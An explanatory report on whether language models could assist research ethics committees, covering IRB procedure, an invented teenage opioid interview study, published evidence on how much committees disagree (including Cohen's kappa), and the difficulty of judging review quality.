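# Automating research ethics review: consistency, shared error and the standardizing of moral judgment

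## What an ethics committee decides, and what a model could do for it

A research ethics committee must approve a study on human beings before it starts. US law calls this committee an institutional review board (IRB), and many other countries call it a research ethics committee (REC). Its members read the protocol, the document that sets out what a study will do, to whom, and with what safeguards. They then issue a determination to approve the study, require changes, defer it or reject it. Researchers have proposed giving part of this work to language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and some institutions have begun to test them. Model-assisted review is ethics review in which a language model checks, summarizes, flags or recommends, regardless of who makes the determination.

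Ethics committees exist because researchers who judged their own studies sometimes did grave harm. In the best-known American case, the Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972 and withheld effective treatment from them. Congress responded by setting up a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 supplied the principles for the main US regulation, the Common Rule. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1991 and barely changed it until a large revision in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The rule applies to research that the agencies conduct or fund, and many institutions follow its standards in their other studies too.

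### The committee and its procedure

*Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a committee to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer questions about it but takes no other part in the review. The committee may invite outside experts, who do not vote.

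In an invented study, researchers want to interview 15- to 17-year-olds who misuse opioids about how they started and what keeps them from seeking help. The study has ten sites in different US states and pays each participant 150 dollars. The researchers ask to waive parental permission because many of the parents do not know about the drug use. US institutions that take part in a federally supported multi-site study must normally rely on a single committee. A private foundation funds this study, so that rule does not apply, and each of the ten institutions sends the protocol to its own committee. Each committee applies the federal standards as institutional policy.

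At each site, the researchers submit the protocol with the consent documents, recruitment material and interview questions. Office staff check that the file is complete and consistent, for instance that the consent form and the protocol state the same payment. Someone then chooses the level of review.

- **Exempt** research falls outside most of the rule. Many interview studies with adults qualify, but the exemption for interviews does not extend to children, so the opioid study cannot use it.
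- **Expedited** review means that the chair, or one or more experienced members whom the chair picks, decides without a meeting. It is open to the kinds of research on a government list, interviews among them, unless the reviewer finds more than minimal risk. An expedited reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes but cannot reject it.
- **Full committee** review takes place at a meeting with a majority of members present, at least one of them a nonscientist. Approval needs the votes of a majority of those present.

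Much of what an ethics committee decides depends on whether a study poses only minimal risk. A study meets this threshold if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

If the opioid study goes to a full meeting, members discuss it, usually ask for changes, and vote after seeing the researchers' response. If they reject it, they must give their reasons in writing and let the researchers respond. Officials of the institution may still block a study the committee has approved, but they may not authorize one without its approval. Once interviews begin, the researchers must get the committee's approval before making any change, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard, and must report unexpected problems promptly. The committee may send someone to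 observe the consent process and can suspend the study.

After a full meeting approves a study, the committee normally reviews it again at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. If the study qualified for expedited review, the committee normally doesn't review it again unless something changes or goes wrong. So the initial choice of review level, which one person may make in a few minutes, also determines how much review the study gets later.

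### What a study must satisfy

The Code of Federal Regulations lists the findings that a committee must make before it approves a study. Some are largely checks of fact, on which two careful readers of the same file should agree. Others require members to weigh one good against another. The regulation does not make this distinction, and several of the classifications below are debatable.

| The committee must find that | Kind of question | In the opioid study |
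|---|---|---|
| The design is sound and exposes nobody to needless risk | Mostly fact, with technical judgment | Do the researchers need names, or would code numbers do? |
| Risks are reasonable in relation to benefits and to the importance of the knowledge | Values | Is a better picture of teenage opioid use worth some risk of exposure? |
| The selection of participants is fair | Both | Do the sites recruit only from poor districts, and is there a good reason? |
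| Researchers will seek informed consent, unless the rule allows a waiver | Fact for the contents of the form, values for the waiver | Does the form list the risks? May parents be left out? |
| Researchers will document consent, or have grounds not to | Mostly fact | Would a signed form be the only record linking a teenager to the study? |
| Someone will monitor the data for safety, where appropriate | Mostly fact, with technical judgment | Who acts if a participant describes a recent overdose? |
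| Privacy and confidentiality have adequate protection | Both | Where are the recordings, and is that safe enough? |
| Participants open to pressure have extra safeguards | Fact that safeguards exist, values on whether they suffice | Is a counselor on call enough? |

Values enter the decision mostly through the adjectives "reasonable", "equitable", "adequate" and "appropriate". The rule does narrow the weighing in one respect, because members should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks. A member may reasonably fear that the results will contribute to a crackdown on teenage drug users, but the committee should not refuse the study for that reason.

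### Where ten committees could differ

Committees are most likely to disagree about whether the risk is minimal, because the general definition does not specify whose daily life to use for comparison. (The separate definition for research on prisoners specifies healthy persons.) One committee may compare the interview with the daily life of a teenager who already buys opioids from strangers, and decide that it adds little risk. Another may use an average healthy teenager for comparison and consider what could happen if a recording leaked, such as arrest, expulsion from school or violence at home.

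That judgment determines what the committee must require. If the study stays within minimal risk, the committee needs adequate arrangements for the teenagers' agreement, which the rule calls assent, and for parental permission, where one parent can be enough. If the risk is greater and the participants gain nothing directly, the committee may approve only a minor increase over minimal risk. The interviews must also resemble the participants' ordinary experiences and be likely to yield vitally important knowledge about their condition. Where permission is required, both parents must then normally give it. These rules for children date from 1983. *2024 Announcements & News Releases* (2024), from OHRP, the federal office that oversees the system, lists an October 2024 amendment to bring them into line with the revised Common Rule.

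A committee can approve the request to leave parents out in two ways. It can use the general waiver of consent, which is available only for minimal-risk studies that the researchers could not practicably carry out otherwise, and only if the waiver does not harm the participants' rights and welfare. Or it can use the regulation's provision for children whom parental permission is not a reasonable way to protect, such as those who are neglected or abused. The committee must then substitute some other protection, and local law must permit the waiver. Emory University's *Waiver of Parental Permission*, guidance for its own researchers, acknowledges that studies of teenage drug use may be impossible without a waiver, and says such waivers usually, though not always, go to minimal-risk research. Still, a committee might reasonably hold that the parents of a 15-year-old who misuses opioids ought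 to know. Better evidence on how such parents react would help the committee decide, but it would not settle how much a teenager's privacy should count against a parent's claim to be told.

Some differences would come from the law. The federal rule defines a child as someone below the legal age of consent for the study's treatments or procedures, under the law of the place where the research happens. HHS, the US health department, explained in archived guidance that minors who may legally consent to certain treatments may count as adults for research that consists of those treatments. States differ on when a minor can consent to addiction care, and it is doubtful that an interview about drug use counts as care. Committees in different states could therefore correctly reach opposite decisions on parental permission.

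Committees could also disagree about the payment, because the rule tells researchers to minimize undue influence but gives no figure. One member might consider $150 fair pay for an afternoon and a painful conversation, while another might worry that a teenager dependent on opioids could not refuse it and may spend it on the drugs. A committee could cut the amount, ask for vouchers instead of cash, or leave the payment unchanged. Committees could also differ on what confidentiality interviewers must promise, since state laws on reporting child abuse limit what interviewers can keep secret.

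A committee's decisions also depend on its experience. A board that mostly reviews drug trials may look for the wrong risks in an interview study. In *EthicAlly*, which describes a prototype ethics tool for the social sciences and humanities, Grohmann (2025) notes that ethical models from biomedicine can fit poorly with research involving complex social and cultural questions, and that some fields lack committees with the right expertise.

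### Language models, fine-tuning and retrieval

Review on this scale is expensive. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, cite a 2023 report by an accrediting body that put annual IRB budgets between about $295,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the number of studies and staff. One leading US academic center told them it spent around $4.5 million in 2024. There is also a backlog of proposals. Supporters of automation quoted by Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, expect models to catch errors and omissions so that members can focus on the harder ethical questions.

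A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. They then train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. Given a protocol and asked to list risks that the consent form omits, it will produce a list that may be useful but may also include a plausible description of a regulation that does not exist. The choice of words usually involves some chance, so the same protocol can get different comments on different runs. All committees that use the same model also share its weights and whatever slant on moral questions the training left in them.

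Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. An ethics office could collect its old protocols and the committee's letters about them, and adjust a model's weights until its comments resemble those letters. The model then reproduces the committee's habits, including the bad ones. If members have always overlooked weak data security in interview studies, the letters contain no complaints about it, and the model's comments probably won't either. The label "fine-tuned" is also not always accurate. Hosseini and colleagues cite a preliminary review of 42 ChatGPT-based applications for IRB work, of which only four had any training specific to the purpose, one of them on a single consent form.

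A retrieval system searches a store of documents, such as the federal rule, state statutes, the institution's policies and past determinations, and gives the model the passages that seem relevant along with the protocol. The model's weights stay the same. For the opioid study, each site could store its own state's law on when minors may consent to care. Staff can replace a document when the law changes, and members can open the passage to check whether it supports the model's comment. The main weakness is that the search can miss the statute that matters. The model may then answer from general patterns in its training, and the tone of the answer may not reveal the gap.

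Developers can use these parts to build anything from a completeness checker to a system that drafts the determination. In *Chat-IRB*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) propose combining fine-tuning with retrieval, for uses ranging from screening before review to decision support. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* describes work in Japan, where some boards write little more in their comments than that there are no issues. Any such system needs access to the files, which can include the name of a clinic or tribal community that the published paper would leave out. Hosseini and colleagues warn against sending these files to commercial services without clear guarantees.

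They also argue that people must always make the final decision, because ethical oversight involves value judgments. US law supports this view with its rules on members, meetings and votes. But a model can still influence how people vote. If its summary of the opioid protocol opens with the 150 dollars and mentions the storage of the recordings only in the last line, the members will probably talk about the money.

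The single-committee rule already lets one board decide for every US site of a federally supported study, but the next study may go to a board whose members have different instincts. A model that hundreds of boards consult would apply the same tendencies across studies as well as sites. This could remove arbitrary differences between committees, or it could replace many moral judgments with one. If the model flags a consent form that omits the duty to report abuse, every committee using it benefits, including those that would have missed the omission. If it tends to treat a $150 payment as undue influence, it pushes every committee the same way, and the disagreement that might have alerted someone to a problem shrinks or disappears.

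## Measuring how much committees disagree

Researchers measure disagreement between ethics committees by comparing their responses to the same protocol. Most of the evidence is a by-product of ordinary research. For example, a team that needs approval at thirty hospitals keeps the replies and later publishes a comparison. A few researchers have tested committees deliberately, by asking them to review a copy of an old application, sending one real study to a dozen committees whose members did not know about the comparison, or telephoning committee chairs to ask about imaginary studies.

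Committees can differ in the level of review they choose, their determination, the changes they demand and the time they take. They may agree closely on one of these and hardly at all on another, so it helps to measure them separately. In *IRB challenges in multisite studies*, McCausland, Haigh and colleagues (2024) describe asking 48 Irish committees to approve the fourth round of a long-running study of ageing among people with intellectual disabilities. Most answered within 13 weeks and six took between 21 and 47 weeks, yet none required a change to the protocol.

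Disagreement between committees is easier to measure than the quality of their reviews, and researchers have studied it more often. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015) found that 61 of the papers it covered (31 percent) examined variation between committees, while 26 compared reviews with an existing standard such as the Common Rule.

### Level of review

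In 2003 McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues reported in *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* how 31 US committees had handled one genetic study of cystic fibrosis. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 sent it to a full meeting. Their estimates of its risk ranged from minimal to high. Reviewers cannot expedite a study they judge to pose more than minimal risk, so the differences in risk estimates probably explain some of the variation in the type of review.

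Committees have disagreed more widely on other protocols. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* (Thompson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient-safety study that one committee declared exempt, without requiring consent, while another gave it full review and required verbal consent from patients and operating-room staff. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, a trade-press report, covers a survey of how 68 hospitals reviewed one study. Most gave it expedited review, some declared it exempt, and 17 percent required a full committee meeting.

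The way researchers package a project can also affect how committees review it. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* (Chaney, Rabuck and colleagues, 2008) describes dealing with 13 committees over a series of projects on depression care in the US veterans' health system. Most sites accepted a whole protocol and handled later modifications as they arose, but others wanted the work in separate parts. One site's committee exempted the first two parts, gave the third a standard review, and decided that the fourth, a piece of software, was not research.

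Shah, Whittle and colleagues directly studied the judgment of risk behind these choices in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*. In 2002 they telephoned the chairs of 188 US committees that review research with children and asked each to rate the risk of several procedures if done on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. The table shows some of the ratings as percentages of chairs. The remaining chairs did not know.

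| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase over minimal risk | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81 | 17 | 1 |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48 | 35 | 9 |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44 | 29 | 19 |
| Allergy skin test | 23 | 43 | 27 |
| Electromyography (recording muscle activity) | 9 | 44 | 41 |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7 | 30 | 59 |
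| Lumbar puncture without sedation | 2 | 16 | 78 |

The chairs largely agreed about a blood draw and a lumbar puncture but disagreed widely about the procedures in between. A committee cannot legally approve a procedure it puts in the last column unless the children stand to benefit directly. Without that benefit, 27 percent of the chairs would have had to refuse an allergy test that 66 percent could have allowed.

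The survey of sexual activity is the closest match to the invented opioid study. If the committees at that study's ten sites judged as these chairs did, about four would call the interviews minimal risk and could consider a general waiver of parental permission. Three would apply the stricter conditions for a minor increase over minimal risk, two could not approve the study without a direct benefit, and one would be undecided. This is only a rough guide, because an interview with 16-year-olds who already misuse opioids differs from a questionnaire for healthy 11-year-olds. The chairs also answered alone, and discussion with other members might have changed some of their answers.

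Some of the variation looks like error. Allergy skin testing is a routine medical test, so it appears to fall within the federal definition of minimal risk, yet 70 percent of the chairs rated it riskier. Shah and colleagues point out that a child's car trip across town in rush hour carries roughly a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the same as the drug study that 59 percent of the chairs considered too dangerous. Ten percent counted payment as a direct benefit to the child, contrary to official guidance. A committee that made this mistake about the opioid study's $150 could approve interviews that a stricter committee would have to reject.

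Older chairs were more likely to rate some procedures as less risky. For a lumbar puncture with sedation, their odds of doing so were about four and a half times as high, although the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 17. Chairs who reported relying on the federal definition tended to rate several procedures as more risky than other chairs did. Reminding everyone of the definition might shift the ratings, but it might not bring them closer to the risks of daily life.

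### The determination

Different levels of review can lead to the same determination, since a full committee and a single expedited reviewer may both approve. The best test of whether determinations differ is a British study, *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016), in which the researchers submitted one application to 12 committees. The application was for a trial comparing two common ways of caring for premature babies who need a blood transfusion. Some doctors stop the baby's milk feeds around the transfusion and others continue them, and nobody knows which practice better prevents a serious gut disease. The researchers proposed to enroll every eligible baby unless the parents declined, an arrangement called opt-out consent.

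The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees the committees, helped arrange the test. Committee members did not know that the application was part of a comparison or that other committees had received it. The researchers sent standardized replies to queries, defended the opt-out arrangement whenever a committee challenged it, and conceded most other points.

Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it, all three because of the opt-out consent. One called it "recruitment without consent" and rejected the trial without any correspondence. Another said the researchers should ask parents, since they had the opportunity. One of the nine that approved the trial had first written that opting out did not seem ethical, but changed its mind after the researchers sent further data. So the outcome depended on both a committee's view of consent and its willingness to hear a reply.

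The HRA asked 88 committees to take part in some blinded exercise, 27 agreed, and the 12 came from those 27. Committees that volunteer for a test of consistency may not be typical, though it is hard to say in which direction.

The HRA has also run its own exercises, called Shared Ethical Debate, in which around twenty committees review an application that has already been through ethics review. Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analyzed two of them in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*. The first concerned a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine of the 15 committees gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or answers before deciding, and six gave an unfavorable one. The second concerned a box meant to make it safer for newborns to sleep in their parents' bed. Fifteen committees gave a provisional opinion and five gave an unfavorable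 one.

These splits are harder to interpret than Gale and colleagues' result. The committees knew they were taking part in an exercise, and Trace and Kolstoe suspect that some overdid the review while others hurried through it to get to the real applications. The committees also could not question the researchers, which settles many doubts in a normal review, so some of the refusals might have turned into approvals after one conversation. Still, committees with similar discussions in their minutes reached different opinions, and Trace and Kolstoe could find no clear reason.

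### Cohen's kappa and agreement by chance

Percentages of agreement can flatter committees, because two committees that approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never notice the same problem. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the agreement that two raters reach with the agreement they would reach if each kept its own approval rate but handed out approvals at random:

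kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Negative values mean less.

Suppose committees A and B review the same 100 protocols. Each approves 80, and they reach the same decision on 74. These totals determine every entry in the table.

| | B approves | B does not approve | Total |
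|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| A does not approve | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the committees acted at random, both would approve a given protocol with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both would withhold approval with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19.

The kappa of 0.19 is a better guide here than the agreement rate of 74 percent, as the second row of the table shows. Of the 20 protocols that A would not approve, B approved 13. They agreed on only seven, and would have agreed on four by chance alone. Agreement on these protocols matters most because an ethics committee exists largely to stop or change studies that should not go ahead as written. The agreement rate becomes more misleading as approval becomes more common. Two committees that each approved 95 of 100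 protocols by drawing lots would agree about 90 percent of the time.

Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006) calculated such a figure for real committees, using 18 applications that had each been reviewed independently by three committees in one English health region. The three reached consistent decisions on 11 applications and differed on seven. If all seven were two-to-one splits, any two committees agreed on an application 74 percent of the time, the same rate as in the invented example. Angell and colleagues report a kappa of 0.286, a little under a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With so few applications, the estimate is very imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73, or from no real agreement to a good deal of it.

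Kappa depends on how often committees approve protocols. With the same 74 percent agreement, two committees that each approve half their protocols would have a kappa of 0.48. Comparing kappas from countries with different approval rates can therefore mislead, so a report should print the underlying table as well. Kappa also does not measure whether decisions are right. Two committees that always followed the same language model's recommendation would have a kappa of 1, even if the model missed the same danger every time.

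### Changes demanded

Committees usually ask for changes before they approve a study, and they differ most in the changes they request. Citing earlier research, including a 2011 literature review by Abbott and Grady, Trace and Kolstoe note that committees tend to be fairly consistent in their final opinions but much less so in the reasons they give.

To measure this, Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments in each committee's minutes into themes, such as the use of vouchers or the wording of the information sheet. They called a theme a top theme if more than half the committees raised it. A committee's consistency score is the share of its themes that are top themes, so a committee that raised only top themes would score 1. They applied the method to both HRA exercises and to the published minutes from the trial in premature babies.

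The average scores were 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial, 0.35 for the sleep box and 0.32 for the premature babies. This means that at least 65 percent of the points on an average committee's list were ones most other committees did not make. The 15 committees that read the herbal medicine protocol raised 130 different themes between them, and only eight came up at more than half the committees. Only one committee in the three exercises had more top themes than other themes, with six out of ten.

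Some of the points were hardly ethical. In the sleep box exercise, 12 of the 20 committees commented on typing errors, grammar or formatting in the information sheet, and ten commented on the scientific justification of the study. Thirteen commented on the vouchers that the researchers meant to offer vulnerable young mothers as an incentive. The minutes of the other seven don't mention the vouchers, though one would expect every committee to discuss such a payment. The herbal medicine committees also disagreed about what counts as "storage" of human tissue under a British statute, which guidance could presumably settle.

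The score is crude, partly because it favors committees that write little. In the sleep box exercise, a committee with seven top themes among 16 scored 0.44, while another with 13 among 43 scored 0.30, although it had raised nearly every widely shared concern. Trace and Kolstoe also counted a theme the same way whether the committee approved or complained. Some committees considered the presence of vulnerable mothers a problem and others thought it necessary to the research, but the score counts them as agreeing. A theme that only one committee raises may be a quibble or a serious flaw that every other committee missed. Researchers can tell which only if they know the protocol's flaws in advance, as Goldman and Katz did when they sent flawed protocols to US committees.

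One committee wanted Gale and colleagues to rewrite their two-page leaflet for parents to cover every area in the national guidance. Another found the same leaflet long and complex, and asked for something briefer. Both eventually accepted it. But ten of the 12 committees objected to the same sentence, which suggested that babies outside the trial might face more risk than babies in it, and all the committees that approved the trial accepted a milder version. So committees can independently identify the same problem, at least when it is easy to see in a short document.

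*Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) compares 54 letters that three committees wrote about the same 18 applications, and finds that informed consent was the most common source of trouble, ahead of scientific design. In the cystic fibrosis study, US committees required between one and four consent forms. Ten of the 31 committees did not require the children's own agreement to the genetic research, so whether researchers had to ask a child depended on which hospital treated the child.

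### Time taken

Of the four kinds of variation, delay is the simplest to record and the one researchers complain about most readily. Whether a review is expedited is a poor guide to how long approval will take. Chaney and colleagues report that expedited review of the cystic fibrosis study took an average of 32 days (range 9 to 72), and full review an average of 82 (range 13 to 252). In the survey of 68 hospitals, approval took between one and 303 days, and expedited review was slower, with a median of 30 days against 25 for full review.

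Some of the waiting has little to do with ethics. In the first round of the Irish study, review by 45 committees took 18 months in all. By the fourth round, the researchers had a letter from their own university's committee and were mostly asking other committees to reaffirm an earlier approval, but six committees still took more than 20 weeks. The delays held up data collection by as much as 11 months and reduced one organization's part in the study. The protocol did not change, so participants gained no visible protection from the delays.

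Differences between committees can also affect who ends up in a study. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* compares hospitals that took part in an international project in lower- and middle-income countries with hospitals that did not. Committees authorized a waiver of consent at 82 percent of the participating hospitals and 47 percent of the others. Committees at the nonparticipating hospitals were also about twice as likely to require a legal review. The comparison cannot establish that the committees kept those hospitals out, because hospitals with stricter committees may also differ in staff or money, and the countries have different laws. But if strict committees do discourage participation, the patients in such a study come disproportionately from hospitals with lenient ones.

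### The STAR-2 study, where committees largely agreed

*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a much smoother approval process. In the STAR-2 study, nurses at 14 US hospitals used pocket cards to record everyday failures at work, such as problems they had to work around. Twelve hospitals obtained approval through expedited review and two through a full committee meeting. No committee asked for revisions to the protocol or the consent form. Approval took 14 working days on average, compared with the 45 that the hospitals' own researchers took to submit the application.

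Patel and colleagues credit the nature of the study and the kit they gave each hospital. A committee in San Antonio had already approved the project, and the kit contained a sample consent form and a ready-made application based on that approval. The local researchers had to do little more than copy the answers into their own committee's form. One hospital's committee accepted the San Antonio decision instead of reviewing the study separately.

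The result is therefore weak evidence that committees agree when left to themselves. It does suggest that some of the apparent disagreement between committees starts with the applications, which people at different hospitals fill in with varying skill. Better applications might then remove some variation without changing how committees think, and checking applications for completeness is one of the more modest jobs people have proposed for language models.

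Even the reviews of STAR-2 were less uniform than they first appear. Of the 13 committees that reviewed it for themselves, 11 used expedited review and two held a full meeting, so two committees picked at random would have chosen the same level of review about 72 percent of the time. The figure for the cystic fibrosis study, the standard example of disagreement, is 64 percent. The two studies differed more in the changes that committees demanded. For STAR-2, 12 of the 13 committees required a consent form where San Antonio had accepted verbal consent, so they agreed with one another but not with the committee whose approval they had in front of them.

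### What one protocol cannot reveal

STAR-2 and the cystic fibrosis study differ in subject, risk, paperwork and year, and any of these differences could explain either result. Most studies of disagreement share this weakness because they follow a single protocol. Trace and Kolstoe found significantly lower consistency scores for the herbal medicine trial than for the other two, which they attributed to how contentious the subject was. Someone who had seen only that trial would have thought British committees less consistent than someone who had seen only the sleep box.

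With only one protocol, researchers also can't tell whether committees disagree because of values or noise. The three committees that turned down opt-out consent may hold a settled view and reject every such trial, which would be a difference in values. Or they may have had an unusually forceful member at the meeting that day and would answer differently in six months, which would be noise. These call for different remedies. To separate them, researchers would have to send each committee several protocols and some of them twice, far enough apart for the members to have forgotten. Neither Gale and colleagues nor Trace and Kolstoe did this. Shah and colleagues did give the same people many cases, but only as one-line descriptions and only once.

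Few studies record committees' reasons in any depth. Researchers have to rely on minutes and letters, and what these include depends on who writes them. Trace and Kolstoe found minutes that reported no issues under a heading but then listed issues of that kind under the reasons for the decision. Without the reasons, researchers cannot tell how much of the disagreement is justified by local facts or law.

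Publication is probably also biased, since a team that waited 252 days for a signature has more reason to write a paper than one that had its approval within a fortnight. Much of the evidence is old, too. The chairs in Shah and colleagues' survey answered in 2002, long before the 2017 revision of the Common Rule. The Irish study and the comparison of hospitals in poorer countries are more recent and confirm that procedures and waiting times can still differ greatly, but they provide little evidence on whether committees now reach the same determinations. Such comparisons also become harder as more countries let one committee decide for all sites. In Britain, where that is the normal arrangement, the trial in premature babies would have gone to a single committee, and nobody would have learned that a quarter of the committees in the test would refuse it.

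An institution that wants to know whether a language model has made its committees more consistent would therefore need to have measured their consistency before they started using it. Angell and colleagues' 18 applications gave an interval for kappa almost 0.8 wide. The width of such an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it would take about 72 applications, each reviewed by three committees. An English committee considers about six studies at its monthly meeting, so the baseline alone would occupy all three committees for about a year.

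## Judging whether a review was any good

Committees can agree with one another and all be wrong. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programs for Congress, ran an undercover test of three review boards that ended in March 2009. Its investigators sent the boards a protocol with a forged medical license for the researcher. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) reports that none of the boards questioned the license. Judging the quality of a review requires comparing it with a standard outside the committees, such as what happened to the participants or a list of flaws known in advance.

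### Why harm to participants is a poor measure

Serious harm is rare in most research, so one committee sees too few cases to show much about the quality of its reviews. Suppose that preventable serious harm occurs in one study in 200 under a weak committee and one in 400 under a good one. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level would require about 9,400 studies from each committee. All the UK's health research committees together gave a final opinion on 3,990 studies in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026). At that rate, they would need nearly five years to review the 18,800 studies required for the comparison.

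Even when harm does happen, it doesn't necessarily show that the review was bad. SACHRP (2023), the committee that advises the US health department on research protections, points out that an ethics committee's job is to weigh risks, not to eliminate them. A participant may therefore come to harm in a study that the committee was right to approve. SACHRP also thinks the worst abuses have probably become less common, but better training of researchers could explain that just as well as ethics review.

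GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that US agencies considered creating a central database of adverse events while revising the Common Rule. Officials thought it could help them compare committees, but the agencies dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the data would be valid.

Some failures are obvious in hindsight. Kutz describes a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug. The drug's warning label listed some of the serious side effects he suffered, but the ethics committee had not made sure that participants learned of them. A case like this exposes one bad review, but it doesn't show how many equally bad reviews did no harm because the participants were lucky.

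A rejected study produces no outcomes, so if a committee turns down the opioid interviews, nobody learns whether it saved a teenager from exposure or prevented research that would have helped others. Even complete data would not settle the value questions. SACHRP accepts that different committees may justifiably reach different conclusions about the same protocol, because the principles they apply carry equal weight and sometimes conflict. Part of every determination therefore has no single correct answer to check it against.

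### Inspections and accreditation

Regulators mostly check whether committees follow the rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) averaged 133 inspections a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) about seven. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 4 percent of the FDA's inspections uncovered problems serious enough for official action, while 52 percent of OHRP's routine inspections found that the committee had broken the rules. The two percentages are not comparable, because the FDA has a separate category for lesser problems and OHRP's figure is based on fewer than a hundred inspections.

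In its letters to committees, the FDA most often cited a failure to keep adequate minutes or to write down procedures. SACHRP notes that inspectors tend to look for things they can easily count, such as whether enough members attended, and are unlikely to object that a committee weighed risk against benefit badly. A committee that approved the opioid study for poor reasons would pass inspection if it recorded the vote properly.

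A deeper check on compliance compares what a board discusses with the criteria in the regulation. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues did this in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), recording 20 meetings at ten leading US academic medical centers. Lidz told Relias Media that the discussions were thoughtful and serious but "sometimes don't cover everything." An omission does not necessarily mean that the board missed a problem, because it may leave some criteria, such as confidentiality, to its staff and a checklist.

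SACHRP also cites four tests that Min-Fu Tsan has proposed for immediate use: whether the committee chose the right level of review, documented every required criterion, handled waivers of consent appropriately and carried out continuing reviews on time. Documentation and timeliness are easy to score. The tests of review level and consent waivers depend on the judgments about minimal risk and parental permission on which reasonable committees differ.

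Accreditation by an outside body covers more, but it is voluntary and expensive, and only a small share of US committees have it. SACHRP calls both accreditation and staff training surrogates, because they measure conditions that ought to produce good reviews. Registration with the government is even weaker evidence of good reviews. GAO's investigators registered an invented board that had only a mailbox for premises, advertised "Fast Approval!", and received a protocol from a real company for a trial involving invasive surgery.

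### Speed and satisfaction

The UK publishes unusually thorough figures on how long ethics review takes. In 2025 its committees took a median of 29 days to give a final opinion on commercially sponsored studies and 28 days on others, against a target of 60. They finished 99.8 percent of drug-trial reviews within the target. The Health Research Authority called this faster than ever. Of the people who gave feedback on working with it, 84 percent rated the experience at least seven out of ten.

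Researchers and patients have good reason to want quick reviews, but none of these figures is evidence of how well a review protects participants. A committee that approved every application unread would improve its median review time and probably its satisfaction score. Review times also depend on when the clock starts and stops. The HRA changed how it measures them after new regulations took effect in April 2026, and warned that reported timelines may look longer for a while.

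Judging reviews by satisfaction may even reward weak ones. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarizes a large US survey from the 1970s by Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum, in which committees that asked for more information or more changes tended to be less popular. Some of those requests were no doubt petty, but a popularity score can't distinguish them from useful ones.

Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, suggests measuring the office and the board's decisions separately. Efficiency is a fair test of the office, though he prefers the full distribution of times to a median because it would show whether complex studies take longer. The board's decisions need a different measure, but governments still tend to focus on speed. *Operation TrialBlazer*, a plan the US health department (HHS) announced in June 2026, lists ethics approval alongside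 contract negotiation as a source of up to 13 months' delay.

### Committees that assess themselves

Many institutions use checklists to assess their own committees. Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues (2014), in *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, describe one that Mahidol University in Thailand applied to two panels of its Faculty of Tropical Medicine. Three office employees who had no vote on the panels extracted 45 months of data, covering 278 new studies and 98 continuing ones, and checked one another's work. They sorted the measures into three groups:

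- **Structure:** the members' qualifications, the mix of expertise and the workload.
- **Process:** how the panels ran meetings and reached decisions, how long reviews took, and visits to research sites.
- **Outcome:** approval rates, the ethical issues that members raised, and researchers' comments about the committee.

"Outcome" here means what the committee produced, not what happened to participants afterwards. Adams and colleagues also looked for ethical issues associated with approval times above the 60-day target, and saw these issues as possible sources of friction with researchers. That is useful to know, but a panel under pressure to meet the target could do so by raising fewer issues. SACHRP compares this danger to schools teaching to the test.

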